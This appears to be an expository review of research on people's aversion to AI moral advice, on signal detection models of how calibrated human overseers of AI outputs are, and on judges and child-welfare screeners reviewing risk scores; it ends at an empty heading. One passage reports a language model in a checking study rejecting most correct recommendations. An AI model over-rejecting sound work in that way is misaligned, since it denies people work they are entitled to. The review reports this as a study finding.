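*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured the AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and the decision didn't seem to need personalisation, meaning attention to someone's individual circumstances. In all other cases they favoured the human (d = −0.50). These effects mean that a random person judging the AI would rate it higher than a random person judging the human about 58% of the time in the first situation and 36% of the time otherwise.

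The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results for all four combinations, here with the decisions split at the median on each dimension:

| | Personalisation less necessary | Personalisation more necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.70 | −0.40 |

This pattern can explain most objections to machines making moral decisions, even though morality is not part of it. People probably doubt that a computer is better than a parole board at judging remorse, and they want the board to consider the prisoner as an individual. Either would be enough to predict aversion. The pattern also fits Dietvorst and colleagues' results fairly well, since watching a model fail makes it seem less capable. MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents the framework as a way to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 papers. However, the framework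 doesn't explain why some participants in 2015 rejected a model they still thought was better than they were.

The researchers also had thirteen people rate how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of 93 kinds of decision involved. Neither rating helped predict when people would favour the AI, whether the researchers combined the two or paired each with one of the original dimensions. This is evidence against the popular idea that people want machines for calculation and humans for anything emotional. It also fits poorly with Castelo and colleagues' account, in which subjective tasks are largely those that people approach with intuition or emotion.

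None of this rules out that people object specifically to machines making moral decisions. The researchers tested about a dozen other factors, from whether the AI was a physical robot to a country's unemployment rate, but not whether the decision was a moral one. The belief that a decision needs personalisation may also be partly moral, since people may feel that they owe it to a prisoner to look at his particular case. And results vary so much within each group that the framework can't reliably predict a new experiment. Even where the AI seemed more capable and personalisation less necessary, the range expected to contain 80% of new results runs from −0.26 to 0.66.

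*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 results on consumers' responses to AI, from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, consumers were slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21), but this aversion has shrunk over time and is close to zero in the most recent years. The change is clearest for judgements about performance and competence. Moral objections may not have faded at the same rate, because people might well come to accept that machines are competent and still think they should not decide who goes to prison.

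The aversion was also smaller in more realistic studies. Most experiments on machine morality use short, artificial scenarios, so they may overstate how much people would object in practice. Aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. Mistakes in the first two can kill people, so it is hard to tell whether the domain or the stakes explain the difference.

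The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* finds that people favour AI more when it is a tangible robot, while *Not all AI is created equal* finds that people respond most negatively to robots. The meta-analyses cover different sets of studies, and their disagreement is a reason not to rely on any single comparison between groups of experiments.

### Are people wary of moral advice from anyone?

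Some of the resistance to machine morality may have little to do with machines. Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Howell about an app called Google Morals. Most of us happily let Google Maps direct us around New York, but something seems wrong with typing a moral question into Google Morals and believing whatever it answers. The example combines a moral question with a machine, so it can't show which of the two bothers us.

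In his own study, which did not involve machines, Andow asked 301 online participants about either the size of a painting, the beauty of a painting or the morality of an action. They considered forming a belief purely from what a friend told them or purely from first-hand experience. They then rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, whether relying on that source was legitimate and whether they would really know the answer.

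| Belief about | Legitimate: friend | Legitimate: first-hand | Knowledge: friend | Knowledge: first-hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A painting's size | −1 | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| An action's morality | −32 | 31 | −22 | 37 |
| A painting's beauty | −48 | 56 | −38 | 53 |

Participants thought they could know a painting's size from a friend as well as from seeing it, but they didn't think they could know that an action was immoral just because a friend said so. They were at least as sceptical of a friend's word about beauty, so the scepticism isn't limited to morality. The results on legitimacy are less clear, because participants thought it less legitimate to rely on a friend about morality than about size, but they also had more doubts about first-hand moral judgement, and the additional drop in legitimacy from relying on a friend was not statistically significant.

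Andow tested three possible reasons for the difference in legitimacy. Two helped to explain it. People see more disagreement, and expect more pretence and lying, about morality than about size. Each reason accounted for about 35% of the difference when he analysed it alone, but these shares probably overlap, and mediation analysis doesn't establish a cause. The third reason, people's beliefs about whether such disagreements have a correct answer, did not reliably account for any of the difference. None of the three reliably accounted for the difference in knowledge.

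If people react to a chatbot in the same way, they will say that nobody should simply believe its moral advice, and they would say much the same about a friend's. An experimenter who compared a chatbot's moral advice with its factual advice, without including a human advisor, could easily mistake this distrust of moral advice for aversion to machines. But Andow's results can't explain why Myers and Everett's participants trusted moral advice less from an AI than from a human expert. Both advisors gave moral advice, so the gap must have come from how participants saw the advisor.

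### What else separates the moral experiments from the factual ones?

To find out whether morality is the dividing line, researchers would have to change the moral content and keep everything else the same. Bigman and Gray had no comparably serious non-moral decision, and the later experiments changed several things together:

| Experiments | Question | Machine's role | What researchers measured | What was at stake |
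|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray | Moral | Mostly decides | Ratings of the decider | Lives or liberty, hypothetical |
| Myers and Everett | Moral | Advises | Ratings of the advisor | Mostly lives, hypothetical |
| Krügel and colleagues | Moral | Advises | Judgement after advice | Lives, hypothetical |
| Logg and colleagues | Factual | Advises | Change in answer | Mostly small prizes |
| Jones and colleagues | Factual | Advises | Change in answer | Nothing |

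People objected most strongly in experiments where a machine made the decision and participants rated it. When a machine gave advice and researchers looked at people's answers afterwards, the advice had a large influence on both moral and factual questions. So people could seem to treat morals and facts differently mostly because of whether the machine decided or advised, or whether researchers measured ratings or behaviour. We can't separate these two explanations using the table, because none of its experiments measured what people do after a machine has decided.

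*AI aversion or appreciation?* finds that, across all kinds of decisions, appreciation of AI is more pronounced in attitudes than in behaviour. If that holds in general, people are a little more favourable to AI in what they say than in what they do. The opposite pattern on moral questions, where people complain about machines and then follow them, would then need its own explanation, which is perhaps the best reason to keep looking for something special about morality.

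High stakes could make people more reluctant to rely on anyone, and could also make them want a human in charge so that there is somebody to blame. A fair comparison of moral and factual questions would need to include low-stakes moral questions, such as who should do the washing-up, and high-stakes factual ones, such as whether a drug will stop a child's heart.

Feedback is harder to equalise between factual and moral questions. Jones and colleagues' participants could adjust to the advisor's record only because somebody told them the right answers, and nobody can do quite the same for moral questions. If people can't tell good factual advisors from bad ones without feedback, they may do no better with moral advisors, and the lack of feedback alone would explain it. But Jones and colleagues are unsure whether their results extend to ethics and politics, where people often have firm views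 tied to their identity.

A few studies come closer to a direct comparison. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), participants chose whether to consult an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in each of 30 factual, emotional and moral situations, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. This design can show how people's choice of advisor changes with the type of question, but not whether they would follow the advice, because nobody received any.

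In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and varied what they learned about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This is some evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, though subjective questions about economics are not necessarily moral ones.

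### An experiment that could settle it

The missing experiment would ask the same people a moral and a factual question about the same case. Pretrial release would suit it well, and it could work like this:

1. Participants read a defendant's file and answer two questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The factual question is how likely the defendant is to miss a court date. The moral question is how justified it would be to make him wear an electronic tag. The researchers choose files on which people are about equally confident in both answers, because Jones and colleagues found that less confident people are much easier to persuade.
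2. An advisor gives its own number for each question. The numbers are the same for everyone, but half the participants read that they come from an AI and half that they come from an experienced court officer.
3. Half the participants can revise their answers in the light of the advice. For the rest, the advisor's number takes effect unless they step in to change it.
4. Everyone also rates how far they trust the advisor and how acceptable its role is, so the researchers can compare what the same person says and does.
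5. Some participants then learn what a panel of judges thought about both questions, and others learn nothing. Using the panel for the factual question as well keeps the two kinds of feedback alike.
6. The researchers vary the stakes, for instance between a tag for one weekend and a tag for six months.

For the participants who can revise their answers, the main result would be a difference between two differences in the weight of advice:

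$$(\text{AI} - \text{human})_{\text{moral}} - (\text{AI} - \text{human})_{\text{factual}}$$

Suppose people give the AI a weight of 0.35 and the court officer 0.45 on the moral question, and 0.45 and 0.30 on the factual one. The AI's weight minus the officer's is then −0.10 on the moral question and 0.15 on the factual one. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.25, which would mean that people discount the AI specifically on morals. A result near zero would mean that they weigh the AI's advice, relative to the officer's, about the same on both questions. Subtracting the officer's weights removes any general wariness of moral advice, such as Andow found.

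The other conditions would test the rival explanations. If people overrule the AI more than the officer, but only when the number takes effect by default, they object to machines deciding, whatever the subject. If the discount appears in the ratings but not in the answers, it mainly reflects what people say rather than what they do. If it appears only for the six-month tag, it is due to the stakes.

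If each participant answered only one question, the experiment would need roughly 400 people for each combination of advisor and question, or 1,600 in all, to detect a difference of 0.10. This assumes that answers vary as much as they did in Logg and colleagues' experiments. Testing whether a difference of that size appears under one condition but not another would require about four times as many people. Asking each person both questions about several files would reduce these numbers considerably, making it more feasible to repeat the experiment with real pretrial officers, who are much harder to recruit than online participants.

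## When is a human overseer miscalibrated?

A human overseer is miscalibrated when they are too strict or too lax, given how often outputs are faulty and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Overseers can also do badly because they can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and being more or less strict won't fix that.

### Strictness and discrimination

Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone detects errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this distinction to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

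The model assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the reviewer rejects any output whose suspicion exceeds a threshold, $c$. Some sound outputs look odd and some faulty ones look fine, so suspicion varies within each group. For sound outputs, it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty outputs, the curve has the same width but a mean of $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"). A larger $d'$ means that the reviewer discriminates better, and a lower $c$ means that the reviewer is stricter. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, the error rates are:

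$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi(c - d') \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(c)$$

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. The best threshold is:

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{P(\text{sound}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}}{P(\text{faulty}) \times \text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

This follows from the fact that accepting and rejecting must have the same expected cost for an output exactly at the best threshold. If one were cheaper, the reviewer could save money by moving the threshold. The expected costs are equal when the faulty curve's height at $c$, divided by the sound curve's height, equals the fraction inside the brackets. For these two bell curves, the ratio of the heights is $e^{d'c - d'^2/2}$, and solving for $c$ gives the formula. (Some papers, such as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, measure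 the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, so their version has no $d'/2$.)

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 factual outputs and 1,000 moral ones, and 100 of each are faulty. A miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer's $d'$ is 1.5, which means a randomly chosen faulty output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one about 86% of the time.

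Sound outputs are nine times as common as faulty ones, but a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The best threshold is therefore 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. The table compares it with three alternatives on the same 1,000 outputs, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm.

| Reviewer | $d'$ | $c$ | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
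|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 1.5 | 0.75 | 23 | 204 | 408 |
| Lax on facts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50 | 60 | 510 |
| Strict on morals | 1.5 | 0 | 7 | 450 | 510 |
| Poor discrimination, best threshold | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 | 361 | 722 |

The reviewer who is lax on facts and the one who is strict on morals each incur about a quarter more loss than the reviewer with the best threshold, but they make very different mistakes. An organisation would rate the strict reviewer best of the four if it counted only misses, but if it counted correct verdicts, it would choose the lax reviewer, who gets 89% right, over the reviewer with the best threshold, who gets 77% right.

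The reviewer with poor discrimination has the best threshold for their ability and still does worse than either miscalibrated reviewer. Telling this person to be stricter or more lenient would only make their results worse.

Researchers can also estimate $c$ and $d'$ from the counts. The strict reviewer rejects half the sound outputs, so $\Phi(c)$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0. The reviewer also misses about 7% of the faulty outputs, so $c - d'$ is about −1.5 and $d'$ is about 1.5. This calculation needs both error rates. If researchers know only that a reviewer rejects 54% of moral outputs, they can't tell whether the reviewer is strict, bad at spotting faults, or reviewing a poor system.

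### When is it right to be strict?

A reviewer with a threshold of 0 is too strict in this example unless moral misses are harmful enough. Accepting a faulty moral output might mean an innocent man wears an electronic tag for six months, while a false alarm might mean a judge spends twenty minutes deciding the case again. If a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of 0 is better than 0.75. If it is about 28 times as bad, 0 is the best threshold.

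Being stricter about moral outputs is also right if they are faulty more often than factual ones. With the original costs, a threshold of 0 is best when about a quarter of the outputs are faulty, and 1.5 is best when about 3.5% are. If a chatbot had those error rates for moral and factual outputs respectively, an overseer who used 0 for moral outputs and 1.5 for factual ones would be perfectly calibrated, even though this is the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

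As AI systems improve, reviewers should become more lenient. If only 1% of outputs are faulty and nothing else changes, the best threshold rises to about 2.35, and the reviewer misses 8 of the 10 faults. Accepting everything would cost 90, and reviewing lowers that only to about 82, before counting the reviewer's salary. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the related criticism of oversight that people build many AI systems precisely to make better decisions than human experts do. To be of much use with a very good system, reviewers must get better at spotting its rare faults.

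Somebody also has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which is a value judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that the EU's AI Act may contain such a judgement. The Act's warning covers only relying on AI too much, which could reflect a choice to tolerate human errors as long as they don't shift power to machines. But they point out that such errors also harm the organisation using the AI and may deprive the people it decides about of a sound decision.

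People can misplace a threshold without having any feelings about machines. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people set the threshold wrongly because they misjudge how common targets are, how serious mistakes are, or how similar targets and non-targets look. A reviewer who has read many news stories about racist chatbots might overestimate how often moral outputs are faulty. Seeing accurate error rates would help this reviewer, but not one who dislikes taking moral advice from a computer.

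### How do researchers measure appropriate reliance?

The weight of advice shows how far people follow a machine, but not whether they follow it at the right times. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for this. Participants again answer before and after seeing the advice, but the researchers count only cases where the AI disagreed with the first answer:

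$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times a wrong answer changed to match correct advice}}{\text{times a wrong answer met correct advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times a right answer survived wrong advice}}{\text{times a right answer met wrong advice}}$$

A perfect reviewer of AI advice would score 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI gave no explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice.

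But the two figures together suggest that people were very poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They kept a right answer 72% of the time, so they gave one up 28% of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong one. People who changed their minds at random would have produced nearly the same result. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people gave up 39% of their wrong answers and 31% of their right ones. That gap is wider, but Schemmer and colleagues tested each measure separately, so it is unclear whether the explanations improved discrimination.

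They also describe the 30% as severe under-reliance, which is doubtful. Their AI was 86% accurate in general, but they chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, so anyone who couldn't tell the AI's good advice from its bad would have done best to ignore it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests more directly whether explanations help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In two comparisons, adding explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not reliably depend on whether the AI was correct. Explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI without making them noticeably better at spotting its errors. When most of the advice is good, following it more often is enough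 to raise the share of appropriate responses.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that accepting an AI's error is not always over-reliance, because a sensible person who follows a good but imperfect AI will sometimes accept its mistakes. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and compare it with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

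For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 60, and an ideal decision-maker could tell which. If the person follows the AI 60 times, but the AI is right in only 40 of those cases, the person gets 60 answers right instead of 100. They followed the AI exactly as often as they should have, so all 40 errors are discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants relied on the AI too much, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

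Jones and colleagues' participants seem to have had the same problem. Without feedback, they accepted 81% of the chatbot's true answers and 48% of its false ones, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.93 and a threshold of about 0.88. If true and false answers were equally common and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best threshold would have been 0.46, so participants were too lax. But moving to that threshold would have reduced their errors only from about 67 to 64 in every 200 answers. This estimate is rough because it pools different people and questions. Still, it suggests that "too lax on facts" describes the problem poorly, since participants mainly needed a better way to tell true answers from false ones.

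Researchers haven't agreed on a standard measure of appropriate reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing approaches. If a person and an AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, one approach counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' approach leaves it out. All three approaches require researchers to know the right answer. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers.

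### What if nobody agrees on the right answer?

Park and colleagues note that moral advice may have no single correct answer. Langer and colleagues argue that an overseer who checks for unfairness needs a standard of fairness before anyone can say what they missed. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with Langer and colleagues' example of an AI that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider counts a result as unfair if a minority group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The AI invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. The employer could reasonably approve the result anyway, on the grounds that one more invitation would have made the rates equal. Whether this approval is a miss depends on whose standard applies. EU discrimination law may require a third standard,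 since it has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuitions.

Some definitions of fairness conflict, so choosing one standard won't satisfy everyone. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give this as one reason why it is hard to test whether oversight works. They contrast checklists, which might cover whether there is a stop button, with experiments that measure whether overseers catch problems. A checklist takes little effort but can't reveal a misplaced threshold. An experiment can reveal one, but only if the researchers have some substitute for agreed answers to the moral questions.

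One substitute is to plant clear violations among ordinary outputs, such as a recommendation for tighter release conditions because of a defendant's religion. Nearly everyone would agree that the reviewer should reject that recommendation. But clear violations are also easy to spot. If they are blatant enough to have a $d'$ of 4, the lax reviewer with a threshold of 1.5 misses fewer than 1% of them, while still missing half of the ordinary faults. Planting many violations also makes faults more common than usual, so a reviewer who notices may sensibly become stricter during the test.

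The test must include clearly sound outputs too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught over 99% of the planted errors, but one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when these came with a detailed account of how another AI had supposedly checked them. This model would have earned nearly full marks on a test with only planted errors. The researchers also checked whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. The same check would be useful with human reviewers, because someone can catch every violation by rejecting everything, without understanding what was wrong.

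For harder cases, researchers could use the consensus of an expert panel. If the panel doesn't know whether a human or an AI wrote each output, any bias against machines stays out of the answer key. The panel will still make mistakes, which can make a reviewer look much worse than they are. Suppose it mislabels a random 10% of the outputs in the worked example. It then calls 180 outputs faulty, but only 90 of them are. A reviewer with the best threshold would appear to miss half of the faults instead of 23%, and to have a $d'$ of about 0.7 instead of 1.5. Researchers could discard the cases on which the panel disagrees, but those are often the ones where a reviewer's judgement matters most.

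Statistical methods can help when right answers exist but are scarce. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024) proposes a machine-learning framework for estimating bias in human decisions without a record of the correct decisions. Such a method can't settle what counts as correct when people disagree about what is fair.

Another approach is to compare a reviewer's quick verdict with the same person's later, more considered view. This judges reviewers by their own values and could reveal approvals they would regret. However, a reviewer with terrible values could pass just by being consistent. The AI may also have influenced the later view, since people's moral judgements shift after they read AI advice. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for a considered judgement of each case before the reviewer sees the AI's output, although people may then defend their first answer out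 of pride.

Researchers don't need an answer key if they change only the source label. If reviewers reject 54% of moral outputs labelled as an AI's and 28% of the same outputs labelled as a colleague's, the label has changed their verdicts. These are the overall rejection rates for thresholds of 0 and 0.75 in the worked example. The comparison doesn't show which threshold is right, and the difference might even be justified if about a quarter of the AI's moral outputs are faulty, compared with a tenth of the colleague's. A reviewer who accepts everything would also pass this test, because the label never changes their verdicts.

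Of these tests, label changes are best for detecting bias against machines, and planted violations are best for detecting gross carelessness. Neither can show that a reviewer is too strict on difficult moral questions. To show that, researchers need to compare the reviewer's judgements with those of a panel or some other defensible standard, and should report how their conclusion changes when they use a different standard.

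Some moral faults don't appear in any single output. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI that scores recorded job interviews and may discriminate against applicants whose first language isn't English. A reviewer with one recording may notice a poor score for a good answer, but would have to compare many applicants to see a pattern. For this kind of fault, the reviewer's sensitivity ($d'$) may be close to zero however hard they try, so missing it wouldn't show that their threshold is badly set.

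### Rejecting a machine because it has no right to decide

A judge who thinks a chatbot's recommendation is probably right, but rejects it because he believes machines have no authority to decide, isn't miscalibrated. Calibration is how well a reviewer's verdicts match the quality of the outputs, and this judge would object even if the chatbot never made a mistake. His objection could still be wrong, for instance if the law does allow a machine to decide, but a better estimate of the chatbot's error rate wouldn't correct it.

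Human reviewers can serve purposes other than accuracy. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, lists several, including giving reasons for decisions, respecting the dignity of the people affected and being accountable. A reviewer who rejects a sound recommendation because it is unexplained and the defendant deserves reasons may be serving one of these purposes well.

If a study records only "accept" or "reject", such objections will look like poor judgement. Suppose a reviewer with the best threshold in the worked example also refuses, on principle, to let the machine decide a random 30% of cases. False alarms rise from 204 to about 413, and misses fall from 23 to 16. Working backwards from these counts gives a threshold of about 0.1 and a $d'$ of about 1.1. The reviewer seems much too strict and worse at spotting faults, although their assessment of the content hasn't changed.

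The obvious remedy is to ask separately whether a recommendation's content is acceptable and whether it may take effect without a human deciding the case afresh. Researchers can also look at what a judge does after rejecting a recommendation. A judge who objects only to the machine's authority will often examine the file and issue the same order, while one who thinks the content is faulty will issue a different one. If a judge objects to the machine's authority only when they dislike its recommendation, the objection is probably an excuse.

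*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants saw the algorithm's decisions as less fair than the human's. This gap disappeared when a human had the final say, even if that person barely scrutinised the recommendation, though among Black liberal participants it only narrowed. This suggests that people care more about a human having authority than about how carefully the human uses it, although some participants may have assumed that even a quick look would catch serious errors.

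The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A judge who glances at each recommendation and signs it has a very high threshold for objecting and will miss nearly every fault, but many people would apparently consider this procedure as fair as a judge deciding alone.

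## What happens when judges, officials and doctors review machine recommendations?

Judges and officials often override machine recommendations, but most judges don't make decisions more accurate by doing so. Reviewers seem better at catching wrong scores than unfair recommendations. It is rarely clear whether a professional overrode a recommendation because it was factually wrong or because it seemed unjust.

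### How much do judges rely on risk scores?

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 cases in which a judge either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the PSA's scores and a recommendation based on them. The researchers also worked out what the tool would have recommended in the other cases, which shows how often judges' decisions matched advice they hadn't seen. The counts below come from the paper's 2024 version.

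| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the tool recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Agreed when the tool recommended a signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Agreed overall | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |
| Required cash bail | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Judges agreed with the tool 76% of the time when they saw its advice and 70% of the time when they didn't. The advice added only about 6 percentage points, so the 76% rate overstates how much judges relied on it. When judges disagreed with the tool, they were usually more lenient.

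It is harder to find out whether the advice made judges more accurate, because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done on a signature bond if the judge required cash bail. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and the same number in each would commit a crime if released on a signature bond. If 20 more people on signature bonds are rearrested in one group, the judges in that group must have released 20 more future offenders. If both groups required cash bail equally often, those judges must also have required it from 20 more people who would not have committed a crime. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups' errors without knowing either group's total.

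Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the advice made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy. This result is weak evidence about how good the advice was. If judges changed their minds only to agree with the tool, they did so in about 6% of cases. Even if every change had been a correction, their error rate would have fallen by only about 6 percentage points.

The tool would have done worse than the judges if its recommendations had taken effect automatically, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. (So would a large language model that the researchers tested in 2024, though models have improved a lot since.) But the tool's predictions may not be to blame, because its recommendations also reflect how much risk the county will tolerate. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human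 Decision-Making* (2020), suggests that the recommendations are too severe unless the county considers missed court dates and new crimes serious enough. A judge who rejected a recommendation of cash bail might therefore have accepted the tool's prediction but disagreed with the county about how much risk justifies bail.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most. They find no evidence that judges rely on them too much. That finding fits how often judges override the scores, but judges who override often could still be accepting most of the bad recommendations.

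### Do overrides improve decisions?

A judge may override a recommendation because she thinks the tool has misjudged the risk, or because she is more willing than the tool's designers to take that risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separate the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they ask what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but is more lenient, gets the same result as the algorithm. If more of the people she releases miss court or are rearrested, she must be worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones. (In the terms of signal detection, this measures her discrimination and leaves out her threshold.)

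The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate their behaviour from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

One study examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had been receiving risk scores since the mid-2000s. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

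The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who seemed similar, so you can't tell who overrides well from the number of overrides. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors in the defendant's file, which predict more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, drug use and money. These differences are only suggestive, because there were only 62 judges and the better group must have been about six people.

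Judges beat the tool in Dane County and mostly lost to the one in this city, but the two comparisons were different. In Dane County, the tool was at a disadvantage if its recommendations were too strict, even if its predictions were good. Angelova and colleagues removed that disadvantage by matching release rates. The tools and judges also differed, so neither result shows how judges compare with algorithms in general.

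In sentencing, a tool can influence judges without reducing crime. Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cutoff, whom the tool recommended for diversion, with nearly identical offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of all those the tool recommended. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

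The evidence on doctors is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues (2023), who found that AI predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of treatment for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which many doctors who departed from medical guidelines did no better than chance. Like the bail judges, these doctors had to know when a generally good rule was wrong about a particular case, although the rules were medical guidelines rather than AI recommendations.

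### Do reviewers notice when a score is wrong?

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to test this on real decisions. Screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. The fault caused some of those records to register as zero, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen.

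The screeners' decisions matched the correct score better than the displayed one. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the reports with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

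Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated fewer of the reports with inflated scores only when the displayed score was in the highest range. The county also marked the most serious reports as mandatory, so screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Screeners investigated 66% of the reports marked mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, but having to get approval to disagree probably makes reviewers disagree less often.

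These results are much more encouraging than Jones and colleagues' finding that people often accepted a chatbot's false answers. The screeners may have done better because they had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had done the job without a score before. Jones and colleagues' participants had only their own reasoning and the chatbot's argument. Someone who judges a call on its own evidence will often reach the right decision whatever the score, so screeners may not even have realised that a score was wrong. Most of the scoring errors were also small.

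Judges seem to catch some errors more readily than others. In Maryland, officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research which found that, for violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly short but discount those that were mistakenly long. A judge who was checking the arithmetic should have caught both. The judges may have noticed only the mistakes that led to sentences they thought unjust.

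### Do reviewers notice unfair recommendations?

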